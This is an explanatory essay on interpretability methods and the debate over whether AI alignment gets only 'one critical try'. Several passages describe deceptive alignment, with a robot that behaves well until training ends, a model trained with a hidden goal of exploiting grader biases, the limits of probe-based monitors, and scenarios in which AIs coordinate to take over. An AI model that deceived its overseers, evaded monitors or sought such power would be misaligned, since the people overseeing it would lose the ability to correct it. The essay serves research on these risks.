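# One critical try and the demand to understand AI models fully

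## Neural networks, interpretability and misalignment

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, rather than only its outputs. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, some researchers have held that developers should understand a powerful model completely before they deploy it. Others think partial understanding is sufficient if it lets developers catch enough of the dangerous failures. They disagree partly about how much interpretability methods can reveal and partly about what happens after a mistake, particularly about the claim that there is only one critical try. According to this claim, the first AI system able to disempower humanity must be safe from the start, because failure would leave nobody able to try again.

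### Weights that nobody wrote

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out random. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. No person chose the values of the 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards.

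Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found inside the company's model Claude while it added 36 and 59. Claude used a method that nobody had programmed, with two parallel paths, one that estimated the answer and one that worked out the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, which was not the method they had seen it use.

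The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input on the way to its output, and they differ from one input to the next. At each layer, GPT-2-XL represents each word or word fragment as a list of 1,600 activations. Replacing "love" with "hate" in a sentence changes those lists but not the weights.

A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most interpretability research looks for meaning in the directions of that space. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, and researchers usually think of it as one such direction. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", so one direction seems to represent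 gender and another royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the general case as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of a feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. They consider three definitions of "feature", adopt one that they admit is slightly circular, and advise against settling on any of them too early.

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a computation. (A neuron is a single position in a layer's list of activations.) When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, features for "Dallas is in Texas" became active first and fed into features for "the capital of Texas is Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, which shows that the network was using the intermediate step.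 *Curve Circuits* (2021) went further with a much simpler ability. It worked out from the weights how an image-recognition network detects curves, then built a set of artificial neurons by hand on the same principles, and these responded to test curves approximately as the natural ones did.

Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because a neuron often stands for more than one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each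 was rarely present, it kept all five, with some interference between them. The team says it is very unclear how far this result from toy networks applies to real ones. A neuron with mixed meanings also does not prove superposition, because features that do not overlap can produce the same effect if they do not line up with the neurons, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. In either case, researchers cannot identify a network's features by examining its neurons one at a time. They have since developed tools to address this, such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separate features.

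### Probes and steering vectors

Some tools can be used without analysing the whole network. The simplest is the probe, a classifier that reads one property from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers because they measure one layer without changing the network. To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without the property, such as requests for help with a cyberattack and ordinary coding questions, and records their activations x at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a list of probe weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for the first group and low for the second. If a layer had only two activations and the fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = 0, an input with activations (3, 1) would score 5 and one with activations (1, 4) would score −2. A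 threshold at zero would flag only the first input.

Probes need little extra computation, because the network already computes the activations they read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes in Gemini against attempts at misuse. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones, less than 10% of the total, to a full language model. Together they missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. But probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and the improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

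Deception is harder to detect than cyberattacks. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70 to 80% of the time on models above 7 billion, and over 90% of the time on versions of those models trained for step-by-step reasoning. The paper also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded deception, depending on the model, so it is doubtful that any single direction can be called "the deception feature".

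A high AUROC can also overstate how useful a probe would be as a monitor. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen case of falsification above a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. But a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and some alarms will be false. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The probe also took its readings from GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of what Gemini had done, so it detected one model's representation of another's conduct rather than the deceiver's own intentions.

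A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations, or subtracts from them, to change what the model does, whereas a probe only reads the activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a vector made by running a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate" and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. The activations h at the chosen layer become h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h₊ comes from "Love", h₋ from "Hate", and c sets the strength. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unaltered model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." With a vector made the same way for weddings, the model wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

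Those are favourable cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's conduct and personality. Earlier work on the same collection had found that steering succeeds for some behaviours and fails for others. Steering works on average, but the size of the effect varies between prompts, and on some prompts the vector pushes the model the wrong way. According to Braun, this happens because a single straight direction is sometimes a poor approximation of how the network represents the behaviour. Still, when changing the activations changes the output, steering shows that the network uses them. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information, which the network may not use.

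### Misaligned models that pass their tests

A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward, and training does not favour either goal. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may walk competently to a red object instead of the door.

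Better testing would catch this, since somebody only has to think of painting a door blue. It may not catch deceptive alignment, in which a model with unwanted goals behaves well because it expects to be tested or retrained. Hubinger and colleagues give a small example. A robot on a three-by-three grid will run five times. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is corner B. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, the trainers correct it, and it wants A from then on. They don't correct it after later runs. The robot knows all this and wants to reach B as often as possible over the five runs. If it goes to B at once, it is corrected and reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. So it goes to A until training ends.

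According to the paper, a model must meet three conditions to behave this way. Its goal must extend past the next update of its weights, or the update's effects would not matter to that goal. It must have some understanding that training selects for a particular objective, and of what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, since otherwise good behaviour would not advance its goal. The paper calls the phenomenon hypothetical and distinguishes whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely.

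If they do hold, tests may not provide evidence that distinguishes an aligned model from a deceptive one. In its first two runs, the robot goes to A both times, as would a robot that wanted A. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if the two give it different probabilities. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is deceptive. If an aligned model and a deceptive one would both pass every test, the suspicion should still be 10% after ten thousand passes. Real deceptive models may make mistakes. If one slipped up on one test in a thousand, 5,000 independent clean results would bring the suspicion below 0.1%. But the developer cannot learn the slip rate from the clean results themselves, and a more capable model should be better at telling when it can misbehave without being caught. More tests of the same kind therefore help only against a model that makes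 mistakes.

The robot that wants A and the robot that wants B behave identically but differ internally, which is the basic case for looking inside. Anthropic reports an experiment in which researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the automated graders used in training. The model tended not to disclose this goal when asked, but interpretability methods found features that corresponded to it. The researchers had planted the goal, so the result is evidence that examining a model's internals can reveal a goal its answers conceal. It is less clear whether the same methods would find a goal that nobody had planted.

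### Complete and partial understanding

Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a network completely or nearly so. Bereska and Gavves describe the goal as a full specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The hope set out in *Curve Detectors* is that there would be a path to reverse-engineering the whole network if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits. Pragmatic interpretability uses partial knowledge of a network's internals to solve specific safety problems and measures success on those problems. The Gemini probes are an example, since they are useful if they stop attacks, even if the rest of the model remains obscure. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in a way that covers both aims, as the ability either to predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs,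 or to use knowledge of its mechanisms for some practical end. The ambitious aim requires far more understanding than the pragmatic one. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Several teams moved towards the pragmatic aim around that time.

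Deceptive alignment gives a reason to inspect a model's internals, but how thorough the inspection must be depends partly on what happens if it misses something. Hubinger and colleagues, drawing on a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought that the first deceptive models to turn on their developers could do catastrophic damage, for example where they ran large-scale infrastructure, but that people would probably still recover. They expected recovery to become impossible later, once the world relied on so many automated systems that a large number of them could fail together. A developer who expects a recoverable failure can use a flawed probe, learn from what it misses and build a better one, but an unrecoverable failure would leave no chance to do so. People might not insist on understanding a powerful model fully before running it if they could survive, notice and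 correct its mistakes.

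## What the claim of one critical try says

### Yudkowsky's statement and Christiano's reply

Discussions of one critical try usually go back to the third point of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, since republished by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Yudkowsky writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, where an unaligned system would kill everybody and nobody could try again. His examples are an AI that can build molecular machines and has permission to do so, one that can get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients for such machines, and one that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

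Yudkowsky concedes in the same point that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, whose mistakes they would survive. But once they run more powerful systems, they can no longer learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error. He attributes most of the danger to this and does not claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks that researchers with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which ideas were right. He also does not ask for proof. He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would call alignment solved if anybody survived. So the 2022 statement does not itself require complete knowledge of a system. A developer with another good reason to expect survivors would satisfy it.

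Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about how far information from weaker systems helps, but he argues for this separately, in points 10 to 14. Developers cannot let an AI behave lethally and then correct it. They have to train it at a capability level where an unaligned system would be harmless, and rely on the result still holding at a level where an unaligned system would be dangerous. Greater intelligence also gives a system new options, so some problems may appear late and others may return after developers patch them early on.

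Yudkowsky's main example is deception. If the alignment problems of superintelligence appear one after another as systems become more capable, and deceiving the developers comes about halfway through, then roughly half of the problems would first appear after systems had started to hide their real behaviour. He guesses the halfway point in the absence of better information. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them all, and find solutions that still held for the real versions. Some problems may have no early version, because an AI may first see a real opportunity to kill and replace its programmers when it is already fully dangerous.

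Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he says that Yudkowsky often equivocates between saying that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and saying that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Researchers can already work on toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they cannot yet meet, and theoretical questions that they cannot yet answer. He worries more that nothing forces them to. Engineers usually fix a problem because their product fails without the fix, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects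 the scientific one less.

Christiano also thinks that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous, and that its coming before other problems matters less than Yudkowsky suggests. If researchers fail to solve deception, they die before they meet the later problems, and if they solve it, those problems are no longer hidden and can be studied. This is a good reply to the claim that hidden problems make the overall situation much worse, but it assumes that researchers will still have enough time to deal with the rest after solving deception.

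They also disagree about the size of the step. Yudkowsky describes a drastic shift from safe to dangerous levels of intelligence, while Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, so no single method has to work across the whole range. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* applies this view to recent models, arguing that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4 as long as developers can manage the change from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and so on. One commenter objected that this approach depends on the AI doing nothing drastic before developers next update their defences. Success with small steps so far is some evidence for Christiano's view, but it is weaker evidence about the step after which an AI could win, because that step changes what the AI stands to gain by misbehaving.

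### Decisive strategic advantage

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks what the phrase means and whether such a try has to happen at all. He first shows that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Somebody who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, because they assume it contains no deadly poison and could not learn from being wrong. This worries nobody, because the assumption is almost certainly true. Similarly, if a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano somehow caused an eruption that killed everybody, nobody would learn from the mistake, but the existing evidence may make that extremely unlikely.

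The danger depends on the probability of failure, which depends partly on facts that nobody controls. Carlsmith imagines developers who cannot tell whether an AI is deceptively aligned. They might survive deploying it without knowing how to prevent deceptive alignment, because their training method does not tend to produce deceptively aligned AIs. He still considers it extremely scary to deploy an AI with a substantial chance of being wrong about it.

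People sometimes get complex technical projects right the first time, as with the moon landing. They usually do this by working in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one, until they have good reason to expect success. AI developers can likewise learn from failures that do not cause extinction, such as a takeover attempt that they catch. Carlsmith thinks the core worry is that developers will not be able to prepare enough in this way. He points out that this is separate from the claim that the first critical try has to go right.

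Carlsmith uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to say when a critical try would occur. An AI, or a set of AIs, has this advantage if it could take over the world by trying. Until an AI has this advantage, people are safe because an attempt would fail, but afterwards their safety depends on the AI's motives. People may not know when they have reached that point, and they will face it again with each more powerful system. There may not be an exact point either, because an attempt has some probability of success, which might rise somewhat with each system in a series.

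An AI has a *unilateral* decisive strategic advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI. Copies of one model that pursue the same goals count as a single AI here. Carlsmith thinks people can, and should work to, avoid this kind of critical try by keeping power widely distributed and defensive technology strong enough that no single AI could defeat everybody else. This would be difficult if one AI could copy or improve itself very fast, or if it started far ahead of the others.

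A set of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if they could take over together and would be able to coordinate the attempt. This is harder to avoid than a unilateral advantage, partly because the natural defence against one powerful AI is to use others. Suppose agent A could take over if agents B, C and D did not hold it in check. A has no unilateral advantage, but the four agents together may have a coordination advantage. They would still need to coordinate, and people might prevent this by monitoring every channel through which the agents could communicate. People could also rely less on AI agents for defence and more on AI systems that are not agents, technology whose properties they can verify, and their own work. Carlsmith thinks such measures could prevent or delay this kind of critical try, especially with systems only somewhat smarter than humans. But if development continues unabated,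 he thinks it likely that some set of AIs will eventually have the advantage.

AIs could also disempower people without coordinating. They have a *short-term correlation* advantage if people could not recover from a number of AIs independently seeking power within a short period. They would be very unlikely to all act at the same instant, but over a longer period they might respond to a common cause. A war or a natural disaster could improve all their prospects at once, or one AI's visible attempt could encourage others to join in. Blocking communication between AIs does not prevent this, so Carlsmith considers a short-term correlation advantage even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage.

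Finally, AIs have a *long-term correlation* advantage if people could not recover even when the AIs' attempts came far apart. This would be more dangerous than the short-term kind, because a looser pattern of misbehaviour would be enough to prevent recovery, but it is easier to avoid. If one AI escapes from a laboratory and another escapes in a different country six months later, people have six months to regain control of the first. In the short-term case, they might have only a few days.

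So people can partly influence whether they face a critical try, and what kind. Whether they could recover from a single escaped AI might depend on how strong the world's defences were. But a commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that the analysis begins early enough. People might lose control before any AI had a decisive strategic advantage, because more capable AI gradually leaves less room for meaningful human control, and they might fail to stop this while they still could. The critical try would then be the decision to start a process that people were unlikely to stop, even if it went badly.

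### Space probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues mostly from cases where serious people had learned a great deal and still failed.

NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could correct problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982, after the lander had worked there for six years, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky compares a mechanism for sending corrections to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without making it weightless. A plan to correct a powerful AI after deployment would have the same weakness as Viking's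 if the AI's first serious fault disabled the means of correcting it.

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment on Earth and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But no test on Earth fully reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky accepts that the earlier learning helped. Without it, he says, the mission would have failed much sooner instead of almost succeeding.

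France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, drawing on its experience of the First World War. Yudkowsky thinks the forts would have succeeded easily in that earlier war. The French command left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would have given French troops time to reach the area. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster, under air cover, and France fell. The line was partly meant to push a German attack towards Belgium, so the plan around the forts was as much to blame as the forts themselves. The French could learn from each engagement, and losing one soldier did not lose the war, but they had no time to rebuild their defences using what they learned. Yudkowsky therefore counts everything France tried as a single try at the war. He compares this to a shoe company, whose founders can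 make many trial shoes but may get only one chance to make the business succeed.

His remaining case is the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. Such reactors ran for many years before one exploded, and their designers had a written theory of why this should not happen. The accident occurred during a safety test, under conditions unlike ordinary operation, so the years of ordinary operation were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

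Yudkowsky argues that the step from AIs that could not kill everybody to AIs that could is larger than any of these changes in conditions, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes. The AI may also respond to the change itself. Lending somebody ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a thief can work out which sum is worth stealing. Similarly, a misaligned AI that reasons well would know that it could not win during a safe experiment. Yudkowsky says he is not recommending that people learn nothing from earlier AIs or rely on theory alone, and he regards both readings as misrepresentations. In his view, people have one try at superintelligence in the sense that France had one try at the war, and all the experiments they can run beforehand are preparation for it.

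The cases show that people can prepare for something and still have only one try at it, and that good preparation can fail. They cannot show how often it fails, because Yudkowsky picked them for their failures. The first moon landing succeeded in conditions that nobody could fully reproduce on Earth, and Germany's invasion of France in 1940 succeeded with only one try. The argument for a high chance of failure therefore rests on his comparison of the steps. That comparison is plausible, particularly the part about an AI that can reason about its own situation, but he does not measure how much knowledge would be lost on the way.

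### Learning something and learning enough

Commenters on the 2026 post ended up arguing over who had misunderstood whom. Oliver Habryka collected earlier remarks by Christiano, Carlsmith and others that he thought misrepresented the claim. One was a 2022 comment in which Sam Marks said that the "first critical try" framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". Habryka wanted people to accept the narrow point, that alignment allows only one critical try, before they argued about how hard alignment is.

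The clearest version of the complaint came from another commenter on *Irretrievability*, who said that Yudkowsky had always asked whether people would learn *enough*, and his critics replied that they would learn *something*. Suppose Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob replies that she is downplaying how selling paintings pays the rent. Bob hasn't answered her question, because the answer depends on how much they earn and how much they owe.

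This answers the literal wording of Christiano's charge, since Yudkowsky states in the 2022 list that weaker systems can provide information. But another commenter reread the list and concluded that Christiano had exaggerated only mildly, because its later points are so negative about the value of that information. That seems fair, since a reader of points 10 to 14 could easily conclude that experiments on weaker systems would contribute little, even though Yudkowsky never says they contribute nothing.

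A commenter named Ryan was surprised by Habryka's complaint, because all the quoted critics seemed to accept that there would be a first critical try. He saw the disagreement as quantitative, about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones, and he did not think Yudkowsky's post had arguments that could settle it. Marks then restated his own view in similar terms. He said that each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe from which people could not recover, and that they can lower it substantially by using less capable AIs to study alignment and control, strengthen the world's defences and do other useful research. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. This continues until there is a catastrophe or people hand over to AIs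 that can manage the risk from then on.

The probability of failure matters even when failure is irreversible. If there are two independent critical tries and each has a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of surviving both is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%. If preparation halves the risk each time, the chance rises to 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, or about 69%. Nobody in the thread had a way to measure the actual probabilities.

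The first of those calculations comes from a comment by Daniel, of the AI Futures Project, who expects several critical tries because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He treats "first" as a matter of degree. Launching the first rocket into orbit is clearly a first try, but sending new astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip hardly counts as one. He thinks superintelligence is closer to the rocket launch, because a new AI may have a different design or training process, its views may change as it encounters new arguments, and it may be able to tell tests from real use. He illustrates how unusual this last problem is by imagining spacecraft software with a variable that is always 1 in tests and 0 when astronauts are aboard, and that affects other parts of a program that nobody can inspect.

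Daniel also says that very realistic tests, together with some way of preventing the AI from recognising them, would make a critical try less of a first. Monitoring and several layers of protection would make it less critical, because an AI that misbehaved would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. He still puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies race ahead as they currently plan, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. Another commenter was more wary of treating the next step as unlike all earlier ones, because experience with forecasting suggests that people can usually learn something from similar cases. On this view, anyone who predicts a sudden break should give a specific argument for it.

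The phrase "one critical try" covers two separate claims. The first is that failure is irreversible, because if an AI, or a set of AIs, uses a decisive strategic advantage against people, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. The second is that earlier evidence does not carry over well enough, so even after success with weaker systems, there is a substantial chance of failure with the first system that could win. Either claim can be true without the other. Drinking a poisoned bottle of water would be irreversible for the person who drank it, but long experience with bottled water shows that poisoning is very unlikely. With the Mars Observer, earlier evidence did not carry over well enough, but humanity could recover from the loss, and engineers could study what had gone wrong.

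Christiano and Marks accept the first claim and mainly dispute the second. Carlsmith treats the second as an open question and asks how far people can prevent the first from becoming true. Interpretability could affect both, because developers who could read a model's goals would depend less on safe tests and might notice a dangerous plan while they could still stop it. One commenter on *Irretrievability* hoped that interpretability would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one in this way. Christiano had already called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about what interpretability could achieve.

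## The argument from one try to full understanding

Somebody could accept that failure would be irreversible, and that success with weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones, without having any view about interpretability. The demand for full understanding needs two more claims, one about what inspection can reveal and one about what an incomplete inspection can miss. The whole argument runs as follows:

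1. People cannot correct a failure at the critical point, when an AI system could first disempower humanity.
2. A model's behaviour in safer settings does not settle how it will behave at that point.
3. Inspecting the model's internals can supply the missing evidence.
4. If the inspection is partial, the fault may sit in the part that nobody examined.

Therefore, developers must understand the model fully before they deploy it.

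This argument is a reconstruction. Several researchers defend parts of it, but none of the works discussed here defends all four premises and the conclusion.

### Who holds which premise

Yudkowsky believes premises 1 and 2. Christiano accepts premise 1 and mainly disputes premise 2. Carlsmith leaves premise 2 open in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*.

Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, defends premise 2 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. Where they are not, researchers have found the problem easily, because the models write their bad reasons into their step-by-step reasoning and misbehave in invented test scenarios. He doubts that detection will stay this easy. A language model can play many characters, and training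 favours the ones that do well at the task. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligent AI, so its misaligned characters tend to resemble the AIs of fiction, which do obvious things like blackmail. A stronger model can imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and if that character is misaligned, it could be much better at hiding it.

Hubinger worries most that training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, will produce deceptively aligned agents, because these tasks reward gathering resources and power. At the start of 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem, and he thinks developers have barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

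He also supports premise 3. He expects that judging models by their behaviour will become harder as they improve, but he sees no similar fundamental reason why inspecting their thinking should. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it is not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about doing so. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), he had gone further and written that he could feel good about humanity's chances only in worlds with powerful tools for seeing what models are doing during training.

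An earlier version of premise 3 came from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. As *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) reports, he thought developers could inspect a model before deployment, throw it away if it had learned something dangerous, and train another. This requires that the model not be actively trying to deceive the inspection tools. But deceptive models are a large part of the reason for doubting behavioural evidence, so the argument needs premise 3 to hold in the case this condition excludes. Hubinger's point about thoughts is meant to cover that case. It is plausible, but it assumes that researchers would recognise the thoughts.

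Yudkowsky does not think inspection is enough. In points 25 to 27 of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that nobody knows what happens inside these models, and that finding that a medium-strength system contains a plan to kill people would not tell anybody how to build a stronger system without one. He adds that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that the detector misses. So he accepts the premises about one critical try but does not draw the conclusion about interpretability.

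Premise 4 appears almost word for word in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between the researchers Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda, moderated by Oliver Habryka. One participant says that if researchers leave most of a model's components unexplained, "the remaining components could contain scheming", another name for deceptive alignment. He offers this as a reason to doubt that this kind of interpretability will ever provide strong evidence that a model is safe, not as a demand that researchers explain the rest.

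The dialogue also gives a reason to expect the danger to lie in the part of a model that an explanation misses. Researchers can score an explanation by replacing part of a model with what the explanation predicts and measuring how much of the model's skill at predicting text survives. On this measure, the small version of GPT-2 is most of the way to GPT-4, because so much of the score comes from simple things like basic syntax. One participant estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reproduce a model no better than GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check his numbers. An explanation that captured 90% might then explain only abilities that weaker and safer models share. Another participant found this compelling but replied that the differences that matter for safety probably come from a few crucial places, which researchers might be able to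 study directly.

Elhage and colleagues perhaps come nearest to the conclusion. In their paper on superposition, they hoped that researchers who could go through all of a model's features would be much closer to showing that certain circuits do not exist in it. They presented this as a promising tool, not a condition for deployment.

### Removing one premise at a time

If people could correct a failure after deployment, partial inspection might be good enough, because developers could learn from what it missed. They would still want to avoid the failure, since even an accident that people can recover from may kill thousands. But they could weigh the cost of a better inspection against the harm it would prevent, as engineers ordinarily do.

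If behaviour in safe settings did settle whether a model is safe, testing might be enough, even with only one try. Hubinger's essay uses Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be, which includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, Hubinger would put alignment at the easy end, with the steam engine, and would expect them to succeed. He thinks the evidence so far does not rule out the Apollo level.

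Tests can also be useful without being conclusive. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith emphasises how much serious work on behaviour could achieve, especially with a lot of AI labour. Such work would make misalignment less likely before anybody looked inside the model, so safety would depend less on that inspection.

Without premise 3, having only one critical try becomes an argument for not building the system. Yudkowsky draws this conclusion in *Irretrievability*. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to make a highly contagious virus that reverses ageing, using the careful methods that get space probes to Mars. The engineer would refuse, because those methods start from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky says people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside language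 models, so a wise engineer would not try to build a superintelligence with current methods either.

There are other ways to reject premise 3. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, particularly against deceptive alignment. If he is right, the missing evidence might come from elsewhere, and a developer would have no special reason either to understand the model fully or to give up. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda expects neither inspection nor testing to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence without a breakthrough. He thinks people must then either refrain from building it, rely on earlier AI systems to find better methods, or go ahead and gamble. So the failure of interpretability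 rules out building the system only for someone who also refuses to gamble and does not expect those earlier systems to help.

If premise 4 were false, a narrow detector might be enough. The participants in the 2023 dialogue discuss asking a model an innocent question and checking whether neurons associated with murder and deception become active. One replies that training a probe would be more effective. A probe would be enough if every dangerous plan had to produce the signal the probe detects. Another participant expects deception to split into many smaller and subtler features that blend into ordinary reasoning about other people, in which case a single probe would miss some.

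A commenter on Nanda's essay proposed a different way to avoid premise 4. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. One person who replied agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Another reply was that researchers can misread information in a part they seem to understand, and that many pieces that make sense separately might do something unexpected together. The proposal shows that premise 4 depends on having to deploy the unexamined part. With present methods, though, removing that part would remove most of what makes the model useful.

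### How much risk a clean audit leaves

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if developers can tolerate almost no chance of a hidden fault. Premise 4 is that the fault may be in the unexamined part, but it doesn't specify how likely that is. One participant in the 2023 dialogue suggested that there is probably no single threshold for how much of a model researchers must explain, and that it is more useful to ask how strongly a given amount of explanation supports the claim that the model is safe.

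Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are misaligned. An audit detects 90% of misaligned models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones (its false-alarm rate). It catches 180 of the misaligned models and misses 20. It flags 40 of the 800 aligned models and passes 760. Of the 780 models that pass, 20 are misaligned, or about 2.6%. All the numbers in this calculation and its variants are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a model that could disempower humanity.

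In general, if p is the chance of misalignment before the audit, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then the chance that a model is misaligned after a clean audit is

p(1−s) / [p(1−s) + (1−p)(1−f)].

The numerator is the share of models that are misaligned and pass, and the denominator is the share of all models that pass. To get the result down to 0.1% with p and f unchanged, developers need a sensitivity of about 99.6%, so the audit can miss only about one misaligned model in 260. But if testing had already reduced p to 1%, the original audit, with 90% sensitivity, would be enough to bring the risk to about 0.1%.

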